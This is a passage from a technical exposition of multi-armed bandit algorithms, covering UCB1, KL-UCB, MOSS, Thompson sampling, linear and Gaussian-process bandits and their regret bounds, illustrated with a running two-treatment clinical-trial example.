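The first two terms are equal when δ = √(8K ln T / T), which gives a worst-case bound of 2√(8KT ln T) + 4.3K, of order √(KT ln T). With two arms, only one is inferior, and the same argument gives a bound of about √(8T ln T), or 858 for 10,000 patients. This worst case occurs at a gap of 0.086, close to the gap in the running example.

This is nearly the √(KT) rate that no rule can beat, and much better than the T^(2/3) rate of rules that fix their exploration in advance. Han and colleagues showed that the extra √(ln T) factor comes from UCB1 itself rather than from another weakness in the proof. For normal rewards with standard deviation σ, UCB1's regret on the hardest problem is at least about 0.35σ√(KT ln T) when the horizon is long.

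### Epsilon-greedy and the 2002 experiments

Suppose the doctor uses epsilon-greedy with a constant exploration rate of 10%. Half of the random choices are B, so at least one patient in twenty gets B for as long as the trial continues. This loses 50 cures for 10,000 patients and 5,000 for a million. The regret is linear in T because the doctor keeps testing B at the same rate long after the answer is clear. For 10,000 patients, this compares well with UCB1, which loses about 88 cures. For a million, UCB1 loses only about 250, according to the formula of Han and colleagues.

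The rate therefore has to fall, and Auer and colleagues proved that regret is logarithmic if it falls as cK/(d²t), where d is a lower bound on the smallest gap and c is a large enough constant (anything above 5 suffices). The drawback is that the schedule depends on d. With c = 5 and d = 0.1, the doctor chooses treatments at random for the first 1,000 patients and makes about 3,300 random choices in all, for a regret of about 165. If the doctor allowed for a gap as small as 0.02 by setting d = 0.02, the choices for all 10,000 patients would be random.

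They tried their rules on seven problems with rewards of 0 or 1, three with two arms and four with ten. One was the running example, with success rates of 0.9 and 0.8. They averaged the results over 100 runs of 100,000 plays each. A well-tuned epsilon-greedy almost always did best. The main exceptions were two of the ten-armed problems, where it wasted plays by exploring all the inferior arms equally. Its results also worsened quickly when it was badly tuned, and no single value of c worked reasonably well on all seven problems.

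The comparison gave epsilon-greedy an advantage. The experimenters set d to the true gap and searched for the best c on each problem, but a real doctor would know neither value. UCB1-Tuned, a variant that estimates each arm's variance and uses it to narrow the bonus, did nearly as well in most cases without such help. It also clearly beat plain UCB1, although Auer and colleagues could not prove a regret bound for it.

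A hundred runs may also be too few. Garivier and Cappé repeated the problem with rates 0.9 and 0.8 for 50,000 runs and found that even 1,000 runs gave unreliable results, which made risky rules, particularly UCB1-Tuned, look better than they are. This happens because the regret of a single run has a very skewed distribution. In most runs the learner soon ranks the arms correctly, but occasionally the best arm starts badly, the learner switches to another, and the mistake lasts for a very long time. These rare runs contribute a lot to the average, and a small sample can easily miss them. Fan and Glynn (2025), in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, likewise identify a poor start by the best arm as the most likely cause of unusually large regret. They show that a UCB rule can make such runs rarer by exploring more, which raises its average regret.

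### KL-UCB and the constant

UCB1's confidence bounds ignore how much an arm's results vary. KL-UCB, the rule that Garivier and Cappé analysed, replaces them with bounds based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, as Lai had done. The index of an arm with average x after n plays is the highest q between 0 and 1 for which

n × KL(x, q) ≤ ln t.

KL-UCB differs from Lai's index in using the current round instead of the horizon, and in not reducing the right side as the arm accumulates plays. For the earlier record of 80 cures in 100 patients, at t = 10,000, UCB1 gives B an index of 1.23, which is impossible as a cure rate, while KL-UCB gives 0.93. At an average of 0.8, B needs about 207 patients for its KL-UCB index to fall to 0.9, and the Lai-Robbins formula gives the same number.

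Garivier and Cappé proved that KL-UCB attains the Lai-Robbins limit when rewards are 0 or 1. The same regret bound holds for all rewards between 0 and 1, because 0-or-1 rewards are the least concentrated of those with a given mean. Since KL(p, q) is at least 2(p − q)², this regret bound is never worse than the best one available for Hoeffding-style bonuses. The proof requires a wider confidence bound, with ln t + 3 ln ln t instead of ln t on the right side. At t = 10,000 that raises the right side from 9.2 to 15.9, and Garivier and Cappé recommend omitting the extra term in practice.

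In their simulations of the running example, they compared KL-UCB with a version of UCB that already uses the narrower bonus √(ln t / 2n). In theory, KL-UCB should play B a little under half as often. It did better, but by less than that, and it stayed well below the Lai-Robbins curve up to the last round, the 20,000th. The advantage was larger with ten arms whose success rates were all 10% or lower, as is common in advertising, because the results of such arms vary much less than a fair coin's.

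KL-UCB also has a weakness when rewards can take many values. In a third simulation, rewards followed exponential distributions cut off at 10, and KL-UCB did clearly worse than UCB1-Tuned. Its bounds allow for rewards that are always either 0 or 10, but the actual rewards varied far less. A version that used the divergence between exponential distributions did about as well as UCB1-Tuned. *Kullback-Leibler upper confidence bounds for optimal sequential allocation* (2012) develops this approach for a broad class of one-parameter families and for distributions with finitely many values, where the learner estimates the whole distribution from the data.

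### MOSS and the logarithm

The extra √(ln T) in UCB1's worst case comes from a bonus that keeps growing for every arm, including those the learner already knows well. In 2009, Audibert and Bubeck, in *Minimax policies for adversarial and stochastic bandits*, removed it with a rule called MOSS, whose bonus is

√( max{ ln(T / (Kn)), 0 } / n ).

Under MOSS, an arm that has had its equal share of T/K plays gets no bonus, and the learner judges it by its average alone. With two treatments and 10,000 patients, a treatment loses its bonus once 5,000 patients have received it. The regret of MOSS is at most 49√(KT) on every problem, which matches the lower bound apart from the constant.

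The constant in MOSS's bound of 49√(KT) matters at ordinary horizons. For two arms and 10,000 rounds, the bound is 6,930. Audibert and Bubeck say that more careful tuning would reduce the 49 to 5.7, giving a bound of 806, only slightly below UCB1's guarantee of 858. MOSS also requires the horizon as an input, and its gap-based bound contains an additional factor of K. Audibert and Bubeck expected UCB1 to do better when the gaps are fixed and the horizon is long.

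Ren and Zhang list several later rules that are optimal in both senses, attaining the Lai-Robbins constant and the √(KT) rate. These include KL-UCB++, which Pierre Ménard and Aurélien Garivier introduced in 2017, and a 2022 combination of MOSS and KL-UCB for rewards between 0 and 1. A doctor using such a rule can do well in the long run on a fixed pair of treatments and also limit regret on the hardest pair.

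Both properties still leave room for large constants at a given horizon, and Ren and Zhang's own theorems address this for normal rewards. They study a UCB rule with a bonus of σ√(2 ln T / n), where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, and show that for T of at least about 100,

R_T ≤ Σ σ²(2 ln T + 4) / Δ_a + Σ Δ_a.

The Lai-Robbins formula is Σ 2σ² ln T / Δ_a, so the finite bound exceeds it by little more than a constant for each arm. With a gap of 0.1, a standard deviation of 0.5 and 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 56 and the formula gives 46. The improvement comes from treating the errors of all rounds together. UCB1's proof adds up the failure probabilities round by round. Ren and Zhang instead estimate the chance that the best arm's index ever drops too low, which is the same problem as finding the error rate of a significance test repeated after every observation. With a slightly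 smaller bonus, their bound eventually falls below the Lai-Robbins curve by a term of order ln ln T, which fits the simulations in which good rules stay under the curve.

### Regret and unstable allocation

All these rules aim for low average regret, but a rule can achieve this even if the number of times it plays each arm varies widely between runs. In *Bandit Allocational Instability*, Chen and Lu (2026) simulated 20,000 runs of Thompson's rule, each lasting 5,000 rounds, on two arms with the same success rate of one half. The number of plays of the first arm varied over almost the whole range from 0 to 5,000. Regret was zero in every run because the arms were equally good.

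They measure instability by the standard deviation of the number of times the learner plays an arm, taking the arm for which it is largest. If R is a rule's worst-case regret and S its worst-case instability, then for any rule with sublinear worst-case regret,

R × S ≥ C T^(3/2)

once T is large, for some constant C > 0.

The argument for two arms starts with g(Δ), the expected number of plays of the inferior arm when the gap is Δ. With no gap, g is T/2 by symmetry. Because regret is Δ g(Δ), a rule with regret at most R must bring g down to T/4 by the time the gap reaches 4R/T. While g is above T/4, the learner has too little data to tell a gap of Δ from one that is larger by about 1/√T. There are about 4R/√T steps of that size between zero and 4R/T, and g falls by T/4 over all of them, so in at least one step it falls by about T^(3/2)/(16R). The expected number of plays differs by that amount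 between the two ends of the step, but the learner cannot tell the two problems apart, so on at least one of them the number of plays must vary by an amount of that order.

For a rule with the optimal worst-case regret of order √T, such as MOSS, the instability is therefore of order T, the largest possible. Strictly alternating the treatments given to patients has no instability, but its regret is linear. Chen and Lu's version of UCB1, with a bonus of f(t)/√n, falls between these extremes. A faster-growing f makes the rule explore more, which raises its regret and lowers its instability. With f(t) = t^(1/4) ln t, both are of order T^(3/4), up to logarithmic factors.

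Their lower bound is asymptotic and does not show how the trade-off depends on the number of arms, K. In August 2026, Wang, Ye and Zhong proved in *Toward the Optimal Regret–Instability Trade-off in Multi-Armed Bandits* that the bound holds at every horizon T > K, with a constant that depends on neither K nor T, as long as the regret is below a fixed fraction of T. They also found a rule for which the product of regret and instability is at most of order T^(3/2) ln K, which is within a factor of order ln K of the lower bound.

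Their rule changes UCB1's index in two ways. It replaces the current upper confidence bound with the lowest value that bound has taken since the learner first played the arm, so a lucky result can never raise the arm's index and set off a run of further plays. It also adds a term proportional to ln(T/n), which favours arms with few plays. If the learner has played one of two equally good arms more often, this term brings their play counts closer together. The learner can choose the term's strength, accepting more regret in return for more stability.

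Chen and Lu show that instability is greatest when the arms are nearly equal, so it has little effect on the total reward. With two arms, the standard deviation of the regret can stay near √T, up to logarithmic factors, at every point of the trade-off. The variation matters more to people who depend on how often each arm is played. If a platform recommends videos with a bandit rule, two equally good creators can get very different audiences by chance. The variation also affects a statistician who uses the trial's data to estimate cure rates. Han and colleagues proved that ordinary confidence intervals are valid for data from UCB1 in the limit of a long trial, because the variation in each arm's number of plays becomes small relative to that number. But Chen and Lu's theorem implies that when the arms are nearly equal, this relative variation shrinks no faster than 1/√(ln T), which is still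 0.27 after a million patients.

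## Learning across related arms, 2008 to 2012

UCB1 and similar rules learn about each arm separately, so they need enough rounds to try every arm several times. A website whose front page has 20 optional elements has 2²⁰ possible layouts, about a million, and 10,000 visits are too few to test them all. But if each element adds or subtracts a fixed amount of revenue, every visit provides information about many layouts. Between 2008 and 2012, researchers developed rules that use such relations, with regret bounds that do not depend on the number of arms. In the same years, others returned to the rule Thompson proposed in 1933, found that it often beat UCB rules in experiments, and proved that its regret is close to the lowest possible.

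### One step of Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling represents the learner's belief about each arm's success rate as a probability distribution. In each round, the learner draws one value from each arm's distribution and plays the arm with the highest value. The probability of playing an arm therefore equals the current probability that it is the best, as Thompson proposed.

When rewards are 0 or 1, the beliefs about each arm's success rate are usually beta distributions. Beta(a, b) has a density proportional to x^(a−1) (1 − x)^(b−1) on the numbers between 0 and 1, and its mean is a/(a + b). Beta(1, 1) makes every success rate equally plausible. After S successes and F failures, Bayes' rule turns it into Beta(S + 1, F + 1), so the learner needs only two counts for each arm.

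Suppose one treatment has cured 8 of 10 patients and another has cured 3 of 4. The beliefs are Beta(9, 3), with a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.12, and Beta(4, 2), with a mean of 0.67 and a standard deviation of 0.18. If the draws from these beliefs are 0.71 and 0.78, the next patient gets the second treatment. A draw from Beta(4, 2) falls below x with probability 5x⁴ − 4x⁵, which averages 0.63 over draws x from Beta(9, 3). The next patient therefore gets the first treatment with probability 63% and the second with probability 37%. If the patient gets the second treatment and recovers, the belief about it becomes Beta(5, 2), with a mean of 0.71. UCB1 would choose the second treatment for certain, because its index is 1.90 and the first treatment's is 1.53.

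An unlucky start can make follow-the-leader abandon the better treatment permanently, but it only delays Thompson sampling. Suppose treatment A cures 90% of patients but fails its first, and the doctor already knows that B cures 80%. The belief about A's cure rate is then Beta(1, 2). Thompson sampling tries A again only when a draw from this belief exceeds 0.8, which happens with probability 0.2², or 4%. On average, 24 patients get B before A is tried again. If A fails its first two patients, the average wait is 124 patients, and after three failures it is 624. Each further failure makes the wait about five times longer, but a run of failures one patient longer is ten times less likely, since A fails only one patient in ten. The expected loss from these waits therefore stays finite.

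### The experiments of 2011

In *An Empirical Evaluation of Thompson Sampling*, Chapelle and Li (2011) tested Thompson sampling on simulated arms and on selecting advertisements and news articles. They called the method "surprisingly unpopular in the literature" and suggested that this was due to a lack of theory.

In the first simulations, the best of 10 or 100 arms had a success rate of 0.5, and the others were worse by 0.1 or 0.02. Thompson sampling had lower regret than a UCB rule with a tight confidence bound, and in the long run its regret grew at close to the Lai-Robbins rate. It also did better than UCB when the best arm had a success rate of 0.1 and the others 0.08, although the uniform starting belief is a poor fit for such low rates.

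They also tried dividing both parameters of each beta distribution by a number below 1, which narrows the distribution and reduces exploration. This often lowered average regret at ordinary horizons, but regret was very large in some runs. Fan and Glynn later found the same kind of fragility in UCB rules tuned for low average regret.

Another simulation concerned delay, because real websites process clicks in batches. It used ten items, and in each round there was a one-in-a-thousand chance that a new item would replace one of them. The table gives the regret after a million rounds.

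| Rounds between updates | UCB | Thompson sampling | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24,145 | 9,105 | 2.65 |
| 100 | 37,141 | 11,550 | 3.22 |
| 1,000 | 226,220 | 59,256 | 3.82 |

UCB repeats the same choice until new data arrives, so a bad choice can last up to a thousand rounds. Thompson sampling makes a fresh draw each round, so it spreads its choices over several items.

For the advertising test, Chapelle and Li used real users, pages and 66,373 real advertisements, but simulated the clicks. Standard Thompson sampling had a regret of 3.81% in click-through rate, and the best version, which halved the standard deviations, had 3.72%. The best setting of LinUCB, an extension of UCB to models with features, had 4.14%. Always showing the advertisement with the highest estimate had 5.00%, and random selection had 31.95%. The differences between Thompson sampling and LinUCB are small, and the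 simulated clicks followed the same type of model that the learner was fitting, which real clicks may not do. The news test used real clicks from 34 million visits in June 2009 in which Yahoo had shown a randomly chosen article. Thompson sampling was competitive at update delays of 10, 30 and 60 minutes, while UCB did well only when the delay was short.

### Guarantees for Thompson sampling

*Analysis of Thompson Sampling for the multi-armed bandit problem* (Agrawal and Goyal, 2011) gave the first logarithmic regret bound for Thompson sampling. For two arms with gap Δ, the regret is at most of order ln T / Δ + 1/Δ³. The proof uses a threshold of 24 ln T / Δ² plays of the inferior arm, after which that arm's draws are almost always close to its true mean. From then on, the best arm gets a play whenever its own draw exceeds roughly that mean, so the wait between its plays follows a geometric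 distribution, as in the example of the unlucky start. Most of the proof bounds the average wait while the best arm has few plays. For 10,000 patients and a gap of 0.1, the threshold is about 22,000 plays, more than the whole trial, so the proof gives no useful bound at that horizon.

Kaufmann, Korda and Munos (2012), in *Thompson Sampling*, settled whether the rule attains the Lai-Robbins limit, a question they describe as open since 1933. For rewards of 0 or 1 and every ε > 0, they proved that

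R_T ≤ (1 + ε) Σ Δ_a (ln T + ln ln T) / KL(μ_a, μ*) + C,

where C depends on ε and the success rates but not on T. The usual proof for a UCB rule relies on the best arm's index almost never being below its true mean. A Thompson draw is below the true mean about half the time, even after thousands of plays. Kaufmann and colleagues therefore compared the draw with a lower confidence bound instead, and showed that the best arm is very unlikely to go short of plays for long.

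They also simulated the running example, with success rates of 0.9 and 0.8, for 10,000 rounds and averaged the results over 20,000 runs. Thompson sampling had lower regret than KL-UCB throughout. At long horizons, it also beat Bayes-UCB, which uses a high quantile of the belief as an index. All three did much better than ordinary UCB.

*Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling* (Agrawal and Goyal, 2012) gave a second proof within months. The proof bounds the probability of playing an inferior arm by (1 − p)/p times the probability of playing the best arm, as long as the inferior arm's average and draw are both near its mean. Here p is the probability that the best arm's draw exceeds a threshold between the two means, and it approaches 1 exponentially fast as the best arm is played more. This argument gives both the Lai-Robbins constant and a worst-case regret of order √(KT ln T),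 the same order as UCB1's. The instance-dependent bound has an extra term of order K/ε², which for two arms and ε = 0.1 is 200 times an unspecified constant. The Lai-Robbins formula gives 21 for the two treatments, so the theorem explains the rule's long-run growth much better than its good results at 10,000 patients.

### The information ratio

These proofs depend on the details of beta distributions. In *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling*, Russo and Van Roy (2014) gave an argument that applies to many kinds of bandit problem. It uses the learner's expected information gain about which arm is best.

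Let p_a be the learner's current probability that arm a is the best. The uncertainty about the best arm is the entropy H = −Σ p_a ln p_a, which is ln 2, or 0.69, for two arms that are equally likely to be best, and zero once the learner is certain. The information gained in a round, I_t, is the expected fall in this entropy. The information ratio is

Γ_t = (expected regret in round t)² / I_t.

*Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning and Satisficing Thompson Sampling* (2017) describes the information ratio as roughly the regret incurred per bit of information about the best arm. If the ratio is small, the learner can have high regret in a round only when it also learns a lot about the best arm in that round.

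The regret bound takes two steps. Regret in round t is √(Γ_t I_t), so if the ratio never exceeds Γ, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality bounds total regret by √(Γ T × total information). The total information cannot exceed the initial entropy, because each gain is a fall in entropy and entropy never drops below zero. Therefore

R_T ≤ √(Γ T H),

with H the entropy at the start.

For Thompson sampling with K unrelated arms and rewards between 0 and 1, Γ is at most K/2. This is because expected regret depends on how much an arm's predicted reward would rise if the learner discovered that the arm was best, and when that rise would be large, the outcomes also reveal a lot about which arm is best. With two treatments and 10,000 patients, the regret bound is √(10,000 × 0.69), or 83. If the doctor starts out 99% sure that A is better, the entropy H is 0.056 and the bound falls to 24. With many arms, H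 can be as large as ln K, but *A Bit Better?* (2021) removes this logarithm by measuring information differently.

Like those for the Gittins index, these guarantees are averages over the prior, so the figure of 24 does not apply to a trial where B is actually better. The 2012 theorems hold for each fixed set of success rates, and the uniform prior is needed only to run the rule.

UCB1 requires only that rewards lie between 0 and 1, while Thompson sampling requires a prior and a model of how rewards arise. Agrawal and Goyal avoid modelling rewards between 0 and 1 by having the learner convert each one at random to a success or a failure. After a reward of 0.7, for example, the learner records a success with probability 0.7. In complicated models, Thompson sampling can be easier to run than UCB because the learner only has to draw once from its current beliefs and find the best arm for that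 draw, whereas a UCB rule has to construct a confidence set and search it for the most favourable case.

With a million arms, identifying the best one may take far more information than finding a good one. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis for Thompson Sampling with Many Actions* (2018) shows that when arms are related, learning a rough approximation of the unknown parameter is enough for low regret. Linear bandits are the simplest example of related arms.

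### Linear bandits

In a linear bandit, each arm is a vector x of d numbers, and its mean reward is the inner product x·θ*, where θ* is an unknown vector that all arms share. For the website, d is 20. The vector x has a 1 for each element on the page and a 0 for each element left out, and θ* lists how much each element contributes. An ordinary bandit is the special case where each arm has its own coordinate.

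The learner estimates θ* by regularised least squares. After observing rewards y_s for arms x_s, the estimate θ̂ is the vector θ that minimises

Σ (y_s − x_s·θ)² + λ‖θ‖²,

where λ > 0. The first term rewards a good fit to the data. The second pulls the estimate towards zero, which gives the problem a unique solution even when the learner has tried only a few arms. The solution is

θ̂ = V⁻¹ Σ y_s x_s, with V = λI + Σ x_s x_sᵀ.

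The matrix V records how much data the learner has in each direction. In an ordinary bandit it is diagonal, with the entry λ + n_a for arm a, and the estimate is the arm's total reward divided by λ + n_a. With λ = 1, a treatment that cured 80 of 100 patients has an estimate of 0.792.

The uncertainty about an arm x is proportional to its width, w(x) = √(xᵀV⁻¹x). Suppose a page has only two optional elements, and the learner has shown the first element alone to 100 visitors and both together to another 100. With λ = 1, both layouts have a width of 0.10. The layout with only the second element, which nobody has seen, has a width of 0.14, about the same as if 50 visitors had seen it. The learner can work out the second element's contribution from the difference between the other two layouts.

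### The confidence ellipsoid

Varsha Dani, Thomas Hayes and Sham Kakade had analysed an optimistic rule for linear bandits in 2008. Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári (2011), in *Improved Algorithms for Linear Stochastic Bandits*, found a much smaller confidence set for θ*. They proved that with probability at least 1 − δ, in every round at once,

√( (θ̂ − θ*)ᵀ V (θ̂ − θ*) ) ≤ b, where b = σ √( 2 ln( √(det V / λ^d) / δ ) ) + √λ S.

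Here σ is the scale of the noise, whose tails must be no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. S is a known upper bound on the length of θ*. The vectors that satisfy the inequality form an ellipsoid around θ̂, which is narrow in directions with plenty of data and long in directions with little.

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues note that several earlier authors published faulty proofs because they overlooked how the learner's choices depend on earlier noise. Their own proof treats the accumulated noise as a martingale, a process whose next change averages zero given everything so far, and bounds it relative to V, which depends on those choices.

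If θ* lies in the ellipsoid, the predicted reward of every arm x is within b w(x) of the truth. The learner plays the arm with the highest value of

x·θ̂ + b w(x),

which is an upper confidence bound like UCB1's. A separate interval for each arm would have to become wider as the number of arms grew, to keep all of them valid together. The ellipsoid constrains θ* directly, and so covers every arm at once, even if there are infinitely many or the available arms change from round to round.

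The regret bound follows in three steps.

- The best arm's reward is at most its index, which is at most the index of the arm x_t that the learner plays. That index exceeds the true reward of x_t by at most 2b w(x_t), so this is also the most the learner can lose in round t.
- Playing x_t multiplies the determinant of V by 1 + w(x_t)². If the arm vectors have length at most 1, the determinant starts at λ^d and cannot exceed (λ + T/d)^d. The sum of ln(1 + w(x_t)²) over all rounds is therefore at most d ln(1 + T/(λd)). For λ ≥ 1 the widths are at most 1, so the sum of the squared widths is at most twice that.
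- By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the sum of the widths is at most √T times the square root of the sum of their squares, which is of order √(dT ln T).

Since b is of order √(d ln T), the total regret is of order d√T, apart from logarithms. One factor of √d comes from the size of the ellipsoid, and the other from the number of directions the learner has to explore. With 10,000 visitors to the website, d√T is 2,000, while √(KT) for a million unrelated arms is about 100,000, ten times the number of visitors.

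The constants in the bound reduce this advantage. Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1, the arm vectors and θ* have length at most 1, the noise scale is 0.1, λ is 1 and δ is 1%. The theorem then guarantees a regret of at most about 9,600 for 10,000 visitors, where the maximum possible is 20,000. For a million visitors, the bound is about 147,000 and the maximum is 2 million. In a simulation with two dimensions and 10,000 rounds, the new ellipsoid gave much lower regret than the 2008 rule. A version that recomputed its estimate only when det V had grown by a constant factor did about as well with roughly 1/350 of the computation.

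Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues also applied their technique to ordinary bandits and obtained a UCB rule whose regret, with probability 1 − δ, stays below a constant however long it runs. This is compatible with the Lai-Robbins theorem, which concerns expected regret. When the bound fails, regret may grow in proportion to T, so keeping expected regret low requires a δ of about 1/T, and the constant then grows like ln T.

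### Gaussian processes

A linear model cannot describe a drug whose effect rises with the dose and then falls. A Gaussian process allows for such shapes. It is a probability distribution over functions under which the values at any finite set of points follow a joint normal distribution. Its kernel k(x, x′) gives the covariance between the values at x and x′. A common choice is the squared exponential kernel,

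k(x, x′) = exp( −‖x − x′‖² / (2l²) ),

in which nearby points have similar values and the length scale l determines what counts as nearby.

Before any data, the mean is zero everywhere and the variance is k(x, x). After T observations with noise variance σ², let y be the list of observed values, K the matrix of covariances between the observed points, and k_x the list of covariances between x and those points. The beliefs about the value at x are then normal, with mean m(x) and standard deviation s(x) given by

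m(x) = k_xᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y,

s(x)² = k(x, x) − k_xᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k_x.

The mean is a weighted sum of the observed values. The width s(x) depends on where the learner has measured, but not on the results.

In this example, doses range from 0 to 1, the length scale is 0.2 and the noise variance is 0.1. The doctor has tried a dose of 0.5 once and measured an effect of 1. With one observation, the formulas reduce to m(x) = k/1.1 and s(x)² = 1 − k²/1.1, where k is the covariance between the effects at doses x and 0.5.

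| Dose | k | Mean | Width | Mean + 2 × width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.30 | 1.51 |
| 0.6 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.54 | 1.88 |
| 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.90 | 2.22 |
| 1.0 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 2.04 |

*Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting* (Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues, 2009) analysed GP-UCB, a rule that plays the point with the highest m(x) + √β_t s(x), where m(x) is the predicted mean and s(x) is its standard deviation. Always playing the point with the highest mean can get stuck at a local peak, while always playing the most uncertain point wastes measurements on doses that are clearly poor. With √β_t = 2, the next dose is about 0.75, or equally 0.25. Both are far enough from 0.5 to be uncertain, but close enough that the good result at 0.5 still raises the predicted mean a little.

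### Information gain and regret

The regret bound for GP-UCB depends on how much T observations can reveal about the function. For normal noise, the information that observations at a set of points provide is

½ ln det(I + K/σ²).

In the example, one measurement provides 1.20 units of information. A second measurement at the same dose brings the total to 1.52, while one at a distant dose would bring it to 2.40. The maximum information gain, γ_T, is the largest total that any T points can provide. It grows slowly when the function is smooth, because after a while every new point is close to an old one.

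Srinivas and colleagues proved that if the function is a random draw from the Gaussian process and there are |D| options, then with probability at least 1 − δ, for every T,

R_T ≤ √(C T β_T γ_T),

with β_t = 2 ln(|D| t² π² / (6δ)) and C = 8 / ln(1 + 1/σ²). The argument has the same steps as for linear bandits. Regret in a round is at most 2√β_t times the width at the chosen point, large widths mean large gains in information, and the total gain cannot exceed γ_T. In fact, with the kernel k(x, x′) = x·x′ the posterior mean is the regularised least-squares prediction with λ = σ², and the information gain is half the logarithm of the determinant ratio in the linear proof. The number of options enters only through a logarithm, and a second theorem replaces it with the dimension d for continuous domains.

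The rates below omit some logarithmic factors. The Matérn kernel produces rougher functions than the squared exponential, and its parameter ν controls how smooth they are.

| Kernel | Maximum information gain | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | d ln T | d√T |
| Squared exponential | (ln T)^(d+1) | √(T (ln T)^(d+1)) |
| Matérn | T^(d(d+1)/(2ν+d(d+1))) | T^((ν+d(d+1))/(2ν+d(d+1))) |

If the learner assumes only that the function has a limited slope, regret must grow at least like T^((d+1)/(d+2)), which is close to linear in high dimensions. Under the squared exponential kernel, the dimension affects only the power of the logarithm in the bound, but that power still matters at ordinary horizons. For T = 10,000 and ignoring constants, the bound is 921 in one dimension, 2,800 in two, 8,500 in three and more than 10,000 in four.

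Srinivas and colleagues tested GP-UCB on random functions with 1,000 possible points, on 46 temperature sensors in an office and on 357 traffic sensors along a Californian highway. It did about as well as expected improvement, an older rule that had no regret bound. In the first test, the formula for β makes the bonus almost seven standard deviations by the thousandth round, and dividing β by five improved the results. In *Randomized Gaussian Process Upper Confidence Bound with Tighter Bayesian Regret Bounds*, Takeno, Inatsu and Karasuyama (2023) note that practitioners still choose β heuristically because the theoretical value is so large, and propose drawing β at random each round. Shrinking the bonus by hand often improves results, but the theorem's guarantee then no longer applies.

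### Random functions and functions of bounded norm

The theorem above makes the Bayesian assumption that the unknown function is drawn at random from a Gaussian process that the learner knows. The bound holds with probability 1 − δ over both the noise and the draw of the function, so it may fail for some functions. The alternative is to assume that the function is fixed but not too complex, where complexity is usually measured by the function's norm in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space.

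This space contains the functions that one can build by adding up copies of the kernel, centred at different points and multiplied by positive or negative weights, together with the limits of such sums. A single copy of the squared exponential kernel is a smooth bump of height 1, with a norm of 1, and doubling its height doubles the norm. The norm limits how quickly a function can change:

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ‖f‖ √( k(x, x) + k(x′, x′) − 2k(x, x′) ).

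With a length scale of 0.2, a function of norm 1 can change by at most 0.25 between doses 0.05 apart, while a function of norm 4 can change by almost 1.

Srinivas and colleagues also proved a regret bound of order √T (B√γ_T + γ_T), ignoring logarithmic factors, for every function whose squared norm is at most B. The probability is now over the noise alone, which does not have to be normally distributed. Neither theorem implies the other, because a random draw from the Gaussian process is rougher than any function in the space and almost always has an infinite norm.

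The second theorem requires much wider confidence bounds, with β_t = 2B + 300 γ_t ln³(t/δ). At round 1,000 with δ = 0.1, the bonus would exceed 480 standard deviations even if the information gain γ_t were only 1. The learner also has to know B. A learner who does not can start with a guess and keep doubling it, which adds some regret. However, a rule that relies on B to avoid dangerous options may choose one if the guess is too small.

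### Later rates for GP-UCB

For random functions, the gap between upper and lower regret bounds is now small. *Tight Regret Bounds for Bayesian Optimization in One Dimension* (Scarlett, 2018) proved that the best possible regret in one dimension lies between the orders √T and √(T ln T) for the squared exponential kernel and for Matérn kernels with ν > 2. *Improved Regret Bounds for Gaussian Process Upper Confidence Bound in Bayesian Optimization* (Iwazaki, 2025) showed that GP-UCB achieves √T up to logarithms for sufficiently smooth Matérn kernels, and √(T ln² T) for the squared exponential. The power of the logarithm no longer grows with the dimension. *Gaussian Process Upper Confidence Bound Achieves Nearly-Optimal Regret* (2025) proved that total regret can stay below a constant for these kernels if there is no noise.

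For fixed functions of bounded norm, GP-UCB has a regret bound of order γ_T √T, as does a Gaussian-process version of Thompson sampling. Rules that choose their points in batches, without reacting to each result, improve this to √(T γ_T). Later authors found better bounds on γ_T for the Matérn kernel. In two dimensions with ν = 2.5, γ_T √T grows faster than T under the 2010 bound on γ_T, which gives no useful guarantee. Under the newer bound, GP-UCB's regret is at most about T^0.79, and the batch rules achieve about T^0.64, which is optimal up to logarithmic factors that do not grow with the dimension.

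Matching upper and lower bounds were harder to find for the squared exponential kernel. The best upper bound was of order √(T (ln T)^d), and the best lower bound, from 2017, was of order √(T (ln T)^(d/2)). The proof of the lower bound adapts the worst-case argument for K arms. The learner has to find a single bump of height 2ε hidden somewhere in the domain. A squared exponential function of bounded norm cannot be arbitrarily narrow, so only about (ln(1/ε))^(d/2) separate positions fit, and each takes about 1/ε² measurements to check. In 20 dimensions the two bounds differ by a factor of (ln T)⁵, which is about 66,000 for T = 10,000.

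In February 2026, Iwazaki (2026), in *Tighter Regret Lower Bound for Gaussian Process Bandits with Squared Exponential Kernel*, raised the lower bound to order

√( T (ln T)^d / (ln ln T)^d )

for functions on the surface of a sphere. The proof replaces the bumps with a harder family of functions made from spherical harmonics, which play the role on a sphere that sine and cosine waves play on a circle. The same paper lowers the bound on γ_T by a factor of (ln ln T)^d, for any closed and bounded domain. Together these results show that the best existing rules are optimal on the sphere, up to logarithmic factors that do not depend on the dimension. The lower-bound proof does not carry over directly to other domains, such as a cube of possible doses.

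## Sampling to find the best arm, 2002 to 2026

Pure exploration is sampling in which rewards along the way do not count, only the quality of the final choice. Regret counts every reward lost while learning, which suits a trial of treatments for a severe disease because the patients in it need a cure. Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, contrast such a trial with a company that tests several formulas for a skin cream before selling one. A poor formula costs the company no more to test than a good one, and only the quality of the product it launches matters.

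The learner samples for T rounds and then recommends one arm, J. The simple regret is the expected gap of that arm:

r_T = μ* − E[μ_J].

If treatment A cures 90% of patients and B cures 80%, a trial that recommends B one time in twenty has a simple regret of 0.005 cures per future patient. Another measure, the probability of recommending the best arm, counts all wrong recommendations equally, however much worse the recommended arm is.

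Researchers study two versions of the problem. In the fixed-budget setting, the learner has a preset number of samples and tries to minimize the probability of a wrong recommendation. In the fixed-confidence setting, the learner decides when to stop sampling. It must keep the probability of error below a chosen δ on every problem in a class, and tries to use as few samples as possible on average.

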